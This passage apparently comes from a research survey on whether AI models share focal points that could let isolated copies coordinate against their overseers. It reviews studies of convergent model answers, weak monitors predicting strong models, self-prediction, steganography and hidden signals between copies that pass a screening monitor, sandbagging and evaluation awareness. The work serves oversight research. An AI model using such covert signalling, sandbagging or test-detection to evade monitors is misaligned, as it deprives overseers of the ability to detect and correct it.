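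Shared errors can weaken oversight even when no model is trying to coordinate. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test, while a much smaller Qwen model scored 41%. Yet Qwen2.5-72B marked 67% of the Llama model's written answers as correct and 71% of the small Qwen model's.

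### Do they give the same open-ended answers?

Multiple-choice questions limit how much models can differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) instead gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. Answers to the same request from two different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

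Answers to unrelated requests are a weak baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers shared by the original researchers and found that two answers to the same request typically had a similarity score of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs expressing different ideas, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

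Counting ideas shows the overlap more clearly. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% compared time to a river. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the share was 85%, so there is about a 72% chance that two of these answers drawn at random would both use a river.

Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics. Across all twelve, the most common idea made up about 48% of the answers that a model could classify. When a prompt told the models to consider what most language models would write and then do something else, the most common idea still made up about a third of the classifiable answers, though many more answers could not be classified.

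Neither study measured how often people would choose the same metaphors. The river is one of the oldest human images of time, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, so the models may have learned it from people. If so, we can learn little from it about whether strong models share ideas that others would miss.

### From similar answers to shared focal points

In all these studies, the models had no reason to match one another's answers, so the results concern primary salience. Shared habits make matching easier, but players with a reason to match may abandon a habit, as Ballestero and colleagues' models did when they switched from 7 to 1.

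Counting shared errors also misses focal points that are the correct answer to a problem. Schelling's mathematicians could meet at the centre of gravity because both would calculate it correctly. CAPA is designed to subtract this kind of agreement. In Goel and colleagues' illustration, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, while two that are each right half the time may agree on as few as 25%. So strong models could share many focal points that take skill to find without making any of the same mistakes. They would still have to pick the same problem to solve, and the earlier list of numbers had several plausible choices besides the prime.

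In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) show how players can fail to match even when each has found an excellent rule. Zero-shot coordination means working with an unfamiliar partner without practice or prior agreement. In their game, two players each pull one of two identical levers. They gain 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 point if they don't. Each then sees what the other did, and they play once more.

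The players have no shared names for the levers, so in the first round they can only choose at random. They match half the time, for an expected score of 0. If they happen to match, they can use that success as a precedent, and two rules are then equally good:

- Repeat: each player pulls the same lever again.
- Switch: each player pulls the other lever.

Players who match in the first round are certain to match again if both repeat their choice or both switch. If the first round failed, they choose at random again, for an expected score of 0. Sharing either rule therefore earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average. But if one player repeats and the other switches, every success in the first round leads to a failure in the second, and they average −0.5.

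Neither player could discover the problem by testing its rule against a copy of itself, because both rules do as well as possible in that test. When Treutlein and colleagues trained pairs of artificial players separately, some learned to repeat and others to switch. They suggest that a shared preference for simplicity could lead both players to repeat. Models trained on similar text may well share such preferences, but they need to share the one that applies to the game they are playing.

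### Pairing models from different developers

Hayler and colleagues tested whether they do. Five models from different developers (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast) wrote programs to play simple cooperative games. The prompts explained that each program would play with independently written ones, but the models had no chance to test their work. These are average rates of serious failure, such as a score of zero or less:

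| Game | Program paired with itself | Two programs by one model | Programs by different developers' models |
|--|--|--|--|
| Signal a cat or a dog with a light | 0% | 37% | 51% |
| Ten rounds of a similar signalling game | 0% | 13% | 39% |
| Pass each other in a narrow tunnel | 7% | 20% | 17% |
| Signal card 1 or 2 with an action, A or C | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Choose a row and a column of a grid | 0% | 7% | 7% |

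In the first game, models from different developers failed about as often as if each had chosen its code by coin toss. Gemini's programs never failed with one another, and neither did GPT-5.2's, but they failed with other partners 57% and 63% of the time, respectively. Claude's programs mostly failed even with one another. The middle column is based on only three pairings per model, so the figures for single models are rough.

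The programs failed because the models chose different codes, each for a good reason. Many models put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so they used "on" for the cat. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so they used "off" for the first animal. Both codes follow from sorting the options, and nothing in the game favours either way of sorting. Changing the language could also reverse the order of the animals, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) alphabetically.

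The card game has nearly the same structure. Players can take a safe 8 points or use one of two equally good codes to earn 10. In this game, though, models from different developers converged on A for card 1 and C for card 2, and averaged 9.5 points. The alphabet and the numbers each have one familiar order, so there was only one obvious way to match them. The grid game had no safe option, and its scores suggest that just one of DeepSeek's six programs caused all the mismatches.

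Models also matched well when they could rely on how people interpret hints. In another of Hayler and colleagues' games, one player knows which of the partner's cards is the target and hints at it by showing a card of their own. In the hardest cases, the best hint shares no feature with the target. The partner has to reason that a player who meant the other card would have shown a better match for it. Models from four developers won 92% of these cases and all the easier ones.

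Models from different developers share some focal points. In these games, the focal points come from the alphabet, counting and ordinary conversation, which weaker models have also learned. Hayler and colleagues found no case where the models converged on something that only a strong model would identify, but they did not design their games to look for one.

### The newest models

Later models are more compatible with one another. Chirra and colleagues paired programs written by models from different developers in the cooking game Overcooked V2 and in Yokai, a cooperative memory card game. In every version they tested, these mixed pairs scored higher than the best earlier methods had when paired across separate training runs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the two most capable models, formed the most successful pair, as we would expect if strong models were converging.

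We would also expect this result if strong models wrote programs that adjusted better to a partner during play, as with the earlier Overcooked results. These pairings therefore don't show whether models from rival companies would make the same choice if each could choose only once.

In the card game Hanabi, scores can depend heavily on knowing which convention a partner follows. Players give each other limited hints, and groups of experienced players publish conventions for interpreting them. Chirra and colleagues paired programs written by four strong models with a bot that follows one of these published sets. The programs averaged between 7 and 15 points. When the models received the conventions in writing before they wrote their programs, the averages rose to between 18 and 20, close to the 21 that the bot scores when paired with itself.

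The models already knew much of this material. In a separate test, they earned 83% to 89% of the available points for recalling the conventions but got only 42% to 75% of the worked examples right. Imperfect knowledge may explain some of the gap. But even a model that remembered the conventions perfectly would have had no reason to use them unless it expected its partner to do the same.

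## Can a weaker model anticipate what a stronger one will choose?

A monitor can predict which option strong models will coordinate on even if that option isn't obvious to the monitor. The anticipation gap measures how far the monitor's prediction falls short of the best possible one.

The calculation starts with the probability of the stronger model's most frequent choice, because no single guess can be right more often than that. From this, subtract the probability that the stronger model chooses the option the weaker model guesses. Suppose a strong model that is trying to match a copy of itself chooses among five options like this:

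| Option | A | B | C | D | E |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Probability | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Two copies of the stronger model match with probability 0.70² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.515. The weaker model's best guess is A, which is right 70% of the time. If it guesses B instead, it is right 10% of the time, a gap of 0.60 from the best guess. If it guesses A, the gap is zero. Random guesses are right 20% of the time on average, a gap of 0.50, so a confident wrong guess can do worse than a random one.

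The gap can be zero even when the strong model is unpredictable. If it chose each option 20% of the time, every guess would be equally good, so the gap would be zero. But its copies would also match only 20% of the time, so there would be no focal point to anticipate. The worry applies when the match rate is high and the gap is large.

A monitor that can watch several places has an easier task. If the weaker model ranks B first and A second, watching both covers 80% of the strong model's choices.

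### Running the strong model instead of guessing

Running the strong model on the same question is in effect sampling another copy, so an observer who guesses from one run is right 51.5% of the time. That cuts the gap from 0.60 to 0.185. In 20 runs, the chance of never seeing A is 0.3²⁰, or less than one in 20 billion, and A will be the most common answer more than 99% of the time. Twenty runs may not show which of two nearly tied options is more likely, but picking the wrong one then makes little difference. If their probabilities are 0.35 and 0.30, it lowers the chance of guessing correctly by only 0.05.

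Some evidence suggests that small samples predict what larger groups do. Tan and colleagues used pairs of copies in a game of matching page titles to predict how often copies in larger groups would use one another's answers. The median error was 2 percentage points for groups of up to 16.

The predictions got worse as the groups grew, with a median error of 7 points for groups of 64 and 128. Most models shared more than predicted, because copies reacted to what others had written. For example, copies of Gemma 3 27B posted answers more often after reading a longer page. Sampling a model on its own reveals what it finds salient at the start, but not the precedents that copies later set for each other. To capture these precedents, the observer has to show the model what the copies have seen.

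The observer also has to know the question, and a similar one may not be enough. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tried to predict how often models would, for example, lie under pressure or abandon a correct answer when a user objected. They tested 12 model configurations from six developers on nine evaluations. In one method, they ran each model on generated scenarios resembling the real ones. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour averaged only 0.14, where 1 would be perfect. It was 0.11 even when the program that generated the scenarios was given the real questions. One evaluation, on harmful behaviour by AI agents, was an exception, with a correlation of 0.56.

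Finally, the model has to behave the same way when sampled as it does in real use. Blandfort and Pawar note that their method cannot detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that always recognised tests could hide its focal point from an observer who relied on sampling.

Copies that sometimes mistake tests for real use, or the reverse, would be easier to anticipate. Suppose copies choose A in real use and B in tests, but each independently misjudges its situation one time in five. In real use, two copies would match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. In 20 test runs, A would appear about four times on average, and the chance that it never appeared would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. An observer who suspected this should watch every option that appears in the sample instead of only the most common one.

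### Do models know something about themselves that others can't learn?

If the observer can't run the strong model, the next best option might be to train a monitor on records of its past choices. The monitor could still mispredict the strong model if that model had information about itself that the records did not contain. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models have such information about themselves, which researchers call privileged access.

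They trained one model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether a number it gave would be even. They then trained a second model on the same kind of records of the first model's answers. If the records were all that mattered, an equally capable second model should have predicted the first as well as the first predicted itself. These were the results on tasks that neither model had trained on:

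| Model to predict | Predictions by the model itself | Predictions by the other model |
|--|--|--|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% right | 31.8% right (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% right | 36.6% right (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was more capable than Llama but predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. More training data did not close the gap, because accuracy stopped improving meaningfully after about 10,000 examples. Llama predicted GPT-4o slightly better than GPT-4o predicted Llama, although the two models may not be equally predictable. In this pair, a model's capability mattered less than whether it was predicting itself.

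The advantage was limited to simple features of short answers. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when they predicted the length of their own replies or the main character of a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether it would give in to a user's objection (74.5% right, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o). Training models to predict themselves did not clearly make them better at coordinating with themselves. Binder and colleagues note that anyone who wants to know what a model would do could simply run it.

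Later researchers disagreed about what the advantage meant. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that a model might predict itself better than it predicts another model because the two differ in their training data or in what they learn easily. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a related reply, that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, which would explain the advantage because a model is most similar to itself.

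Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) report results that fit this view in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several models to describe what features inside Llama-3.1-8B represented, and another model scored the descriptions out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 on its own features, two close relatives of the same size scored 77, and the unrelated Qwen3-8B scored 70. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored between 64 and 74, depending on how the researchers connected it to the smaller model. These results are only indirect evidence about predicting choices, because the task was to explain internal features.

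*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeats Binder and colleagues' comparison using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which were trained to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the results showed no sign of privileged access. A 2026 survey, *Agentic Large Language Models*, describes the overall evidence on privileged access as mixed.

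If similarity helps one model predict another's choices, a small model from the same family as the strong model might be a better monitor than a more capable model from a different family. But the strong model might also find it easier to coordinate with a model from its own family.

Asking the strong model directly seems to reveal little that could not be learned from other models. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test questions and asked how they would behave, the correlation between their answers and their actual behaviour was 0.24. Other models' self-descriptions predicted the same behaviour better (0.35), and other models' measured behaviour predicted it better still (0.53). Frontier models did not describe themselves detectably more accurately than smaller ones, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small improvement. Models also described their own behaviour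 more favourably than that of a generic AI agent. Poor self-knowledge does not prevent copies of a model from choosing the same option, because they only need to share a habit.

### How well do weaker models predict stronger ones?

The best evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 models answer questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether a self-driving car should swerve. A second model saw one of these answers and predicted how the first would answer a similar question, with at most two details changed. Each predictor tried this with and without the first model's explanation of its original answer. The table gives the share of correct predictions across the models each one predicted:

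| Predictor | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|--|--|--|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 66.9% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% |

Stronger predictors did better, though the two strongest made far fewer predictions than the others, so the comparison is not exact. The weaker ones too often expected a small change in the question to change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B predicted a change 39% of the time, compared with 17% for Gemini 3 Flash. Explanations halved the difference between the weakest and strongest predictors. But the models giving them had no evident reason to hide how they decided, and a model coordinating against its overseers might give a misleading explanation.

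The stronger models were generally no harder to predict. Averaged over the five predictors, predictions without explanations were right 72.5% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 69.5% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano, and 71.2% for Qwen3-32B and 65.7% for Qwen3-0.6B. Gemini 3 Pro was harder to predict than Gemini 3 Flash, at 71.6% compared with 74.6%. One possible reason the stronger models weren't harder to predict overall is that very small models answer less consistently.

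Mayne and colleagues also calculated the accuracy of an ideal predictor that always guesses the model's most likely answer, which is the benchmark for the anticipation gap. Their figures imply that it would be right about 94% of the time for Qwen3-32B and 97% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual predictors averaged 71% for both, so the gaps were about 0.22 and 0.26. With explanations, the gaps fell to about 0.12 and 0.16. Some of the predictors were stronger than these two models, so there can be a sizeable gap even when the predictor isn't the weaker model.

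These questions had only two possible answers, and the predictors had already seen the model's answer to a nearly identical question. Models usually choose a focal point from more than two options, and the monitor may have no comparable example.

For plain focal points, even a weaker model's first answer would often match a stronger model's choice. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and also to pick a word. One group contained 87 models from major developers, and the other contained the remaining 18, which were small open models, models tuned to play a persona, and a search model. The two groups had the same most common answer to 82 of the 96 prompts (85%), so an observer who guessed the second group's most common answer would have had an anticipation gap of zero on those prompts.

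Parikh's groups differ by origin, not measured capability, and the models had no reason to match each other's answers. They might answer differently if they were trying to coordinate, as with the switch from 7 to 1. Individual models can also give unusual answers. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese in all eight attempts, while the most common answer across models was cheddar. An observer who guessed cheddar would have been wrong every time, but running the model once would have corrected the mistake.

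Developers already use small models to predict large ones. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few pieces of text and a larger model checks them together, which is faster than having the larger model write them one at a time. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) points out that a draft model's value depends on how often the larger model accepts its predictions, and that general language ability does not fully determine this. Predicting a particular model is thus partly a separate skill. However, much of the text may be routine, and a focal point that takes insight to find could be one of the few words the draft model gets wrong.

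### A direct test

None of these experiments asked a weaker model to predict a focal point that only a stronger one could identify. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that did, though one may have appeared elsewhere. The closest design uses separate instructions to pick, guess and coordinate. Bardsley and colleagues used it with people, and Aharon and colleagues adapted it for models.

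A direct test would give these instructions to both strong and weak models:

| Instruction | Strong model | Weaker model |
|--|--|--|
| Pick | Choose any option | Choose any option |
| Coordinate | Match a copy of itself | Match a copy of itself |
| Guess | Predict what the strong model chose when coordinating | Predict what the strong model chose when coordinating |

The guessers here, unlike Bardsley and colleagues', would predict a coordinator's choice, because that is what a monitor needs to anticipate. Their prompt should state that the players are strong models trying to match each other's choices, since a real monitor would probably know this.

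Some questions would have obvious focal points and others would have ones that take work to find, such as the only prime in a list of large numbers. The experimenters would ask each model which option is the odd one out. They would keep the hard questions that only the strong model answered correctly, and discard any in which different features single out different options.

One version of the test would shuffle the options between runs, and another would keep the order fixed. With a fixed order, copies could coordinate by choosing the first option, and a weaker model might easily predict that choice.

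The analysis has to allow for an option being the most common by chance. If a model chose uniformly among five options, the most common one in 20 runs would still have an average share of about 0.3 rather than 0.2, which would suggest a gap of about 0.1 where none existed. The experimenters could avoid this by using half the runs to identify the most common option and the other half to measure how often the model chose it.

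The test also needs a second strong model, from a different developer, to guess what the first will choose. Suppose the first strong model chooses the prime in 80% of runs. If the second strong model guesses the prime and the weaker one does not, this would support the claim that weaker models have a blind spot, especially if the weaker model does well on the easy questions. If both guess wrong, the problem is probably that they are unfamiliar with the first model. In that case, sampling the first model's answers or using a monitor from the same family would help more than using a stronger model from another developer.

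The results would count against the claim if the weaker model guessed the prime as often as the strong outsider did, even if it never chose the prime itself. They would also count against it if the strong model could identify the prime but its copies kept choosing the same easier option. Adding a hint such as "check for primes" would show whether the weaker model had failed to consider primes or could not work out which number was prime.

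Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, could distort the results in either direction. A strong model that hid its ability might choose easy options throughout the test, making the blind spot look smaller than it is in real use. A weaker model that guessed badly on purpose would make it look larger. Sandbagging would be difficult to rule out, since Blandfort and Pawar could not fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting in their experiments.

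Experimenters could check for results below chance. If a model misses the distinctive option and has no other reason to favour or avoid it, it should choose that option about a fifth of the time across many shuffled lists of five. A model that chooses it much less often has probably recognised it. Experimenters could also place the same choices inside ordinary tasks and compare the answers with those from the announced test.

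## What do studies of hidden signals add?

Players who only need to meet can do so without messages, because each works out the meeting place alone. But when one player knows something the other needs, they have to communicate. In the game with the light, only Alice saw the animal, so she had to signal to Bob. Anybody watching could have seen the light, but they lacked the shared code for reading it.

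Steganography is the practice of hiding the fact that a message exists. Researchers have studied for decades when an observer who sees all communication can still miss a hidden message, and their results help establish how much secrecy a focal point can provide.

### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, described two accomplices in separate cells who can communicate only through the warden's agents. The warden suspects that they want to plan an escape, so he reads every message and passes on only those that look harmless. He lets them write because he hopes to fool one of them with a forged letter. Ordinary encryption would not help the prisoners, because the warden would realize from a letter in cipher that they had something to hide.

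Simmons showed that they could still communicate secretly. His later paper, *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, adds that under quite reasonable conditions it could be very hard to detect that the hidden channel even existed.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gave a mathematical definition of success, first presented in 1998. The warden reads a message and has to decide between two explanations: it is an ordinary message, or it has something hidden in it. Let P_C(x) be the probability of message x when nothing is hidden, and P_S(x) its probability when something is. Cachin measures the difference between the two distributions by their relative entropy:

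D = Σ_x P_C(x) log₂(P_C(x)/P_S(x))

A smaller D means the signal is better hidden. If D is 0, the two distributions are identical, and reading doesn't help the warden guess.

For other values of D, Cachin shows that a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−D). If D is 0.1, that is at least 93% of the time. But evidence accumulates, so a difference too slight to notice in one message may show up over many. For 50 independent messages, each with a D of 0.1, the total is 5, and the minimum probability of missing the hidden messages falls to 2^(−5), or about 3%.

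The definition assumes that the warden knows what ordinary messages look like, which Cachin admits is a weak point. By the definition, encrypted text is perfectly hidden among random strings, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random strings. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem is worse for language models. To learn what a model's innocent reasoning looks like, an overseer would first have to separate innocent texts from those that carry hidden signals, which the overseer can't yet do.

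### A focal point in place of a key

Cachin also assumes that the warden knows everything about the prisoners' method except a secret key they agreed on beforehand. Isolated copies of a model have had no chance to agree on a key, but a focal point could take its place. If both copies find the same way of reading a message more natural than the others, they can use it as though they had agreed on it.

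Using a focal point in place of a key has a serious flaw. A key protects a message because somebody chose it at random from so many possibilities that an outsider has practically no hope of guessing it. A focal point is useful because a player can find it without being told, but if the observer can find it too, it gives no secrecy.

In the earlier example with five options, two copies matched 51.5% of the time, while an observer who had sampled the model guessed a copy's choice correctly 70% of the time. If the options were codes for reading a message, the observer would pick the right code more often than the intended receiver. The observer could also try all five codes, whereas a random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

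Results on secret keys make the point general. Maurer and Wolf (1997), in *Unconditionally Secure Secret-Key Agreement and the Intrinsic Conditional Mutual Information*, consider two parties who hold related pieces of information, X and Y, while an observer holds Z. The parties may also talk to each other in public. Even so, the rate at which they can produce a secret key is never more than

I(X; Y | Z)

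which is the information that X and Y still have in common once Z is known. If Alice and Bob have both seen the same ten coin tosses and the observer has seen seven of them, three bits remain. That is enough to choose secretly among eight codes.

Independent runs of a model share only the model and the prompt. If an observer knows both, seeing one run's answer (X) doesn't help them predict another's (Y), so I(X; Y | Z) is zero, where Z is what the observer knows. This holds even if the answers always match, because the observer can run the same model on the same prompt and get the same answer.

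This limit applies to observers with unlimited computing power, and a real monitor has much less. A weaker model may fail to find a code that stands out to a stronger one, and the anticipation gap measures this shortfall. So a focal point can only be secret from a particular observer, and overseers can end the secrecy by using a more capable monitor.

### Measuring what one observer misses

Anwar and colleagues define hidden signals in this relative way. They give the same text to a receiver that may understand a hidden signal and to a trusted observer, and ask both to perform a task. Each one's gain is how much seeing the text improves its score. The "steganographic gap" is the receiver's gain minus the observer's.

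For example, suppose the task is to say which of two words a writer had in mind, so guessing is right half the time. If the text raises the receiver's accuracy to 95% and the observer's to 60%, their gains are 45 and 10 percentage points. The gap is 35 points, or 78% of the receiver's gain. If the observer also reached 95%, the gap would be zero, even if the text looked odd.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models they had trained to write their reasoning in code. The coded text raised one model's accuracy on a simple puzzle by 52 points. An observer that had never learned any code missed 92% of that gain, while one that had learned a simpler code missed 29%. Observers given more time to reason about a coded text also narrowed the gap, and more often worked out the code explicitly.

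In another test, a model learned to summarize loan applications in wording that carried information about the decision. Any capable reader could decode this information. The observer was the same model before that training, and it predicted the decision from the summary 88% of the time, as often as the trained model did, so there was no positive gap. A focal point that the observer can find would also produce no positive gap.

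Anwar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 to write in cipher, and observers based on GPT-4.1 recovered more from its texts than observers based on the newer GPT-5. They suggest that models from one family may share tendencies that help them read each other, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards interfered. The first explanation would favour choosing a monitor from the strong model's own family, as some of the research on prediction did.

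The measure can mislead when the observer is weak. A small Qwen model sometimes gained more from a lightly coded text than the receiver did, because it had been much worse at the task without any text. The gap was then negative, even though the small model did not necessarily understand the text better. The measure also requires a text to replay, and there is none when two models simply choose the same option without writing anything for each other. An overseer must then go back to predicting the choice.

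One study of people is encouraging. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues used conversations in which small groups described the same 12 abstract shapes to each other over six rounds and developed their own shorthand. Outsiders who read a single exchange picked the right shape 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% by chance. An off-the-shelf program that matches text to pictures was right 31% of the time, or 55% after training on examples from the same games.

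The groups had no reason to be obscure, so this is a mild test. But Boyce and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Clark and Schaefer in which pairs tried to conceal their meaning, and overhearers could still often tell what the pairs were talking about. Shorthand that people invent together seems to draw on associations that others share.

### Isolated copies with something to convey

*For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) is the study closest to the worry about focal points. It tested whether one copy of a model could convey a choice to another without agreeing on a code beforehand. The sender saw two words, learned which was the target, and wrote a description of each. The receiver saw the words and descriptions, but not the sender's reasoning, and had to name the target. Both knew the rules, but neither got any suggestion about what sort of signal to use or expect.

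Shirnin and Kudelya used 300 pairs of words: 100 pairs of near-synonyms such as "creator" and "maker", 100 pairs of abstract words and 100 pairs of concrete ones. They tested each pair twice, with a different word as the target each time, and counted it as a success only if the receiver was right both times. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. A receiver that always chose the first description, or the same word, would score zero.

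Seven models played under two sets of instructions. At first the sender could write anything it liked, and many senders simply stated which word was the target. Then Shirnin and Kudelya told the sender to avoid signals that an uninformed reader would notice. A small model from 2024, GPT-4o-mini, screened these descriptions, and any trial that it flagged counted as a failure. The table gives the share of successful pairs:

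| Model | No restriction | Told to avoid obvious signals | Same, after screening |
|--|--|--|--|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 65% | 64% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 96% | 54% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80% | 39% | 37% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 97% | 39% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 24% | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69% | 9% | 5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro performed far better than the other models. GPT-oss-120B lost 15 points because of the screening, but the rest failed mainly because the signal did not get through, and rarely because GPT-4o-mini flagged it. The kind of word made little difference, and even near-synonyms were no harder for most models.

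The table gives mixed evidence that this ability rises with capability. In the Gemini and Qwen families the stronger model did better, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than the smaller V4 Flash when it had to be discreet. Shirnin and Kudelya found from its outputs that it often repeated the same reasoning about how to conceal the signal, and used up its limit of 2,500 tokens (pieces of text) before finishing the descriptions. Unfinished trials counted as failures, so its score of 24% is close to chance only by coincidence, and is little guide to how well its copies would understand each other with a higher limit.

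The screening behind Gemini's 92% was deliberately easy to pass, which affects what the score means for oversight. GPT-4o-mini played a casual reader. It was not told about the game, and its instructions were to flag only explicit and obvious markers, not to search for hidden ones. Shirnin and Kudelya state that the score measures coordination that survives a casual check, and that a detector looking for signals might catch more. A trusted monitor would normally be told to look for them.

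The receivers, on the other hand, had the advantage of knowing that one description belonged to a target and that their job was to find it. Shirnin and Kudelya saw no successful coordination in a few informal attempts with receivers that had not been told this. They did not test this systematically, but it suggests that a copy that came across such a text during ordinary work might well overlook the signal. The senders were also following instructions, so the experiment can't show that a model would try this unprompted. The scores could also be too low if the models were sandbagging.

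This game used no key, so an overseer who gave the same text and prompt to another copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro should identify the target about as often as the receiver did. But the overseer would first have to know which text to check and what choice the signal was about.

In a smaller test, senders were told to steer the receiver to the wrong word, while the receiver's prompt stayed the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on all 30 pairs when it also had to avoid obvious signals, compared with 40% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 23% for GPT-oss-120B after screening. The sender only had to aim its usual signal at the other word, but the result still means that a receiver can follow a signal from a copy of itself without being able to tell whether the copy is helping.

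### When another model reads the signal

Shirnin and Kudelya did not test a monitor that knew about the game. The nearest substitute is an experiment in which the receiver was a different model from the sender, since such a receiver is an outsider who knows what to look for. It used 30 pairs of words, and the senders again had to avoid obvious signals and pass the screening:

| Sender | Read by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Read by GPT-oss-120B | Read by Qwen 3.6 Plus |
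|--|--|--|--|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 70% | 53% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 83% | 100% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 60% | 40% | 100% |

Models understood outsiders less well than their own copies, as in the earlier games with unfamiliar partners. But the contrast is smaller than it looks. Shirnin and Kudelya chose these 30 pairs because all three models had already succeeded on them with their own copies, so the 100% scores with copies were guaranteed. On a fresh set of pairs, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3.6 Plus would presumably score much lower with their own copies, as they did on the full 300.

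The top row matters most for an overseer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the three at conveying the target discreetly, yet the other two still read its signals on 70% and 53% of pairs, well above the 25% expected by chance. If its copies had relied on something that only a model of its ability could see, the others should have done no better than guessing. Gemini also read GPT-oss-120B's signals better than GPT-oss-120B read Gemini's, as we would expect if a more capable observer misses less.

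These figures are imprecise because they come from only 30 pairs. The 95% confidence interval is about 25% to 58% for the lowest score (40%) and about 66% to 93% for the highest (83%). The selection may also have favoured pairs whose signals are easy for any model to read. Repeating the test on all 300 pairs, with weaker models as informed readers of Gemini's descriptions, would give a much better estimate of what a trusted monitor could catch.

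## Have AI agents used focal points to collude?

Collusion harms a third party, but in most of the experiments so far, nobody lost anything if the players matched. Economists have long studied collusion in markets, where the third party is the customer. Sellers earn most as a group if they all charge a high price, but each can gain by charging slightly less than the rest. If they keep prices high tacitly, competition law may not apply to them, because it generally requires an agreement.

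Sellers who collude without talking to each other also have to settle on one high price out of many, and a focal point can give them that price.

### Credit card rates in the 1980s

Many US states set a ceiling on the interest rate that credit card issuers could charge. *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion* (Knittel and Stango, 2003) tested whether these ceilings helped issuers keep rates high. The most common ceiling was 18%. An earlier version of the study reported that well over half of the issuers in its sample charged exactly the maximum.

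Issuers can all charge the maximum without colluding. Suppose the ceiling is 18%. If competing issuers would otherwise charge 20%, the ceiling is binding, and they all charge 18% because the law stops them from charging more. But if competition would have brought the rate down to 15%, an issuer charging 18% is relying on the others not to undercut it. Knittel and Stango built a statistical model to separate these cases, and estimated that a significant share of issuers matched a ceiling that was not binding. This matching was less common where the ceiling was higher and more common where a few issuers dominated the market. It became rarer by the end of the decade, as the market became national.

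Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan (2024), in *Who Bears the Welfare Costs of Monopoly?*, describe further evidence from Knittel and Stango that the gap between card rates and issuers' cost of funds was wider in states with fairly tight ceilings than in states with none. A ceiling that only restrained issuers should have narrowed the gap, but a wider gap makes sense if the ceiling also gave them a rate to converge on.

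A rival explanation is that banks lacked the technology to charge different customers different rates. Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan argue against this using data from 1975 to 1982. Banks whose lowest card rate was below the ceiling did not lower that rate after surprise cuts in interest rates, although rates on comparable consumer loans fell. This is good evidence of weak competition, but it does not show that a focal point was the cause. Identical rates also don't rule out communication between issuers. California's attorney general sued two banks for fixing card rates, and they settled for $55 million.

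Lewis (2015) found in *Odd Prices at Retail Gasoline Stations* that US petrol stations charged more, and changed their prices less often, in places where more prices ended in odd digits, especially 5 and 9.

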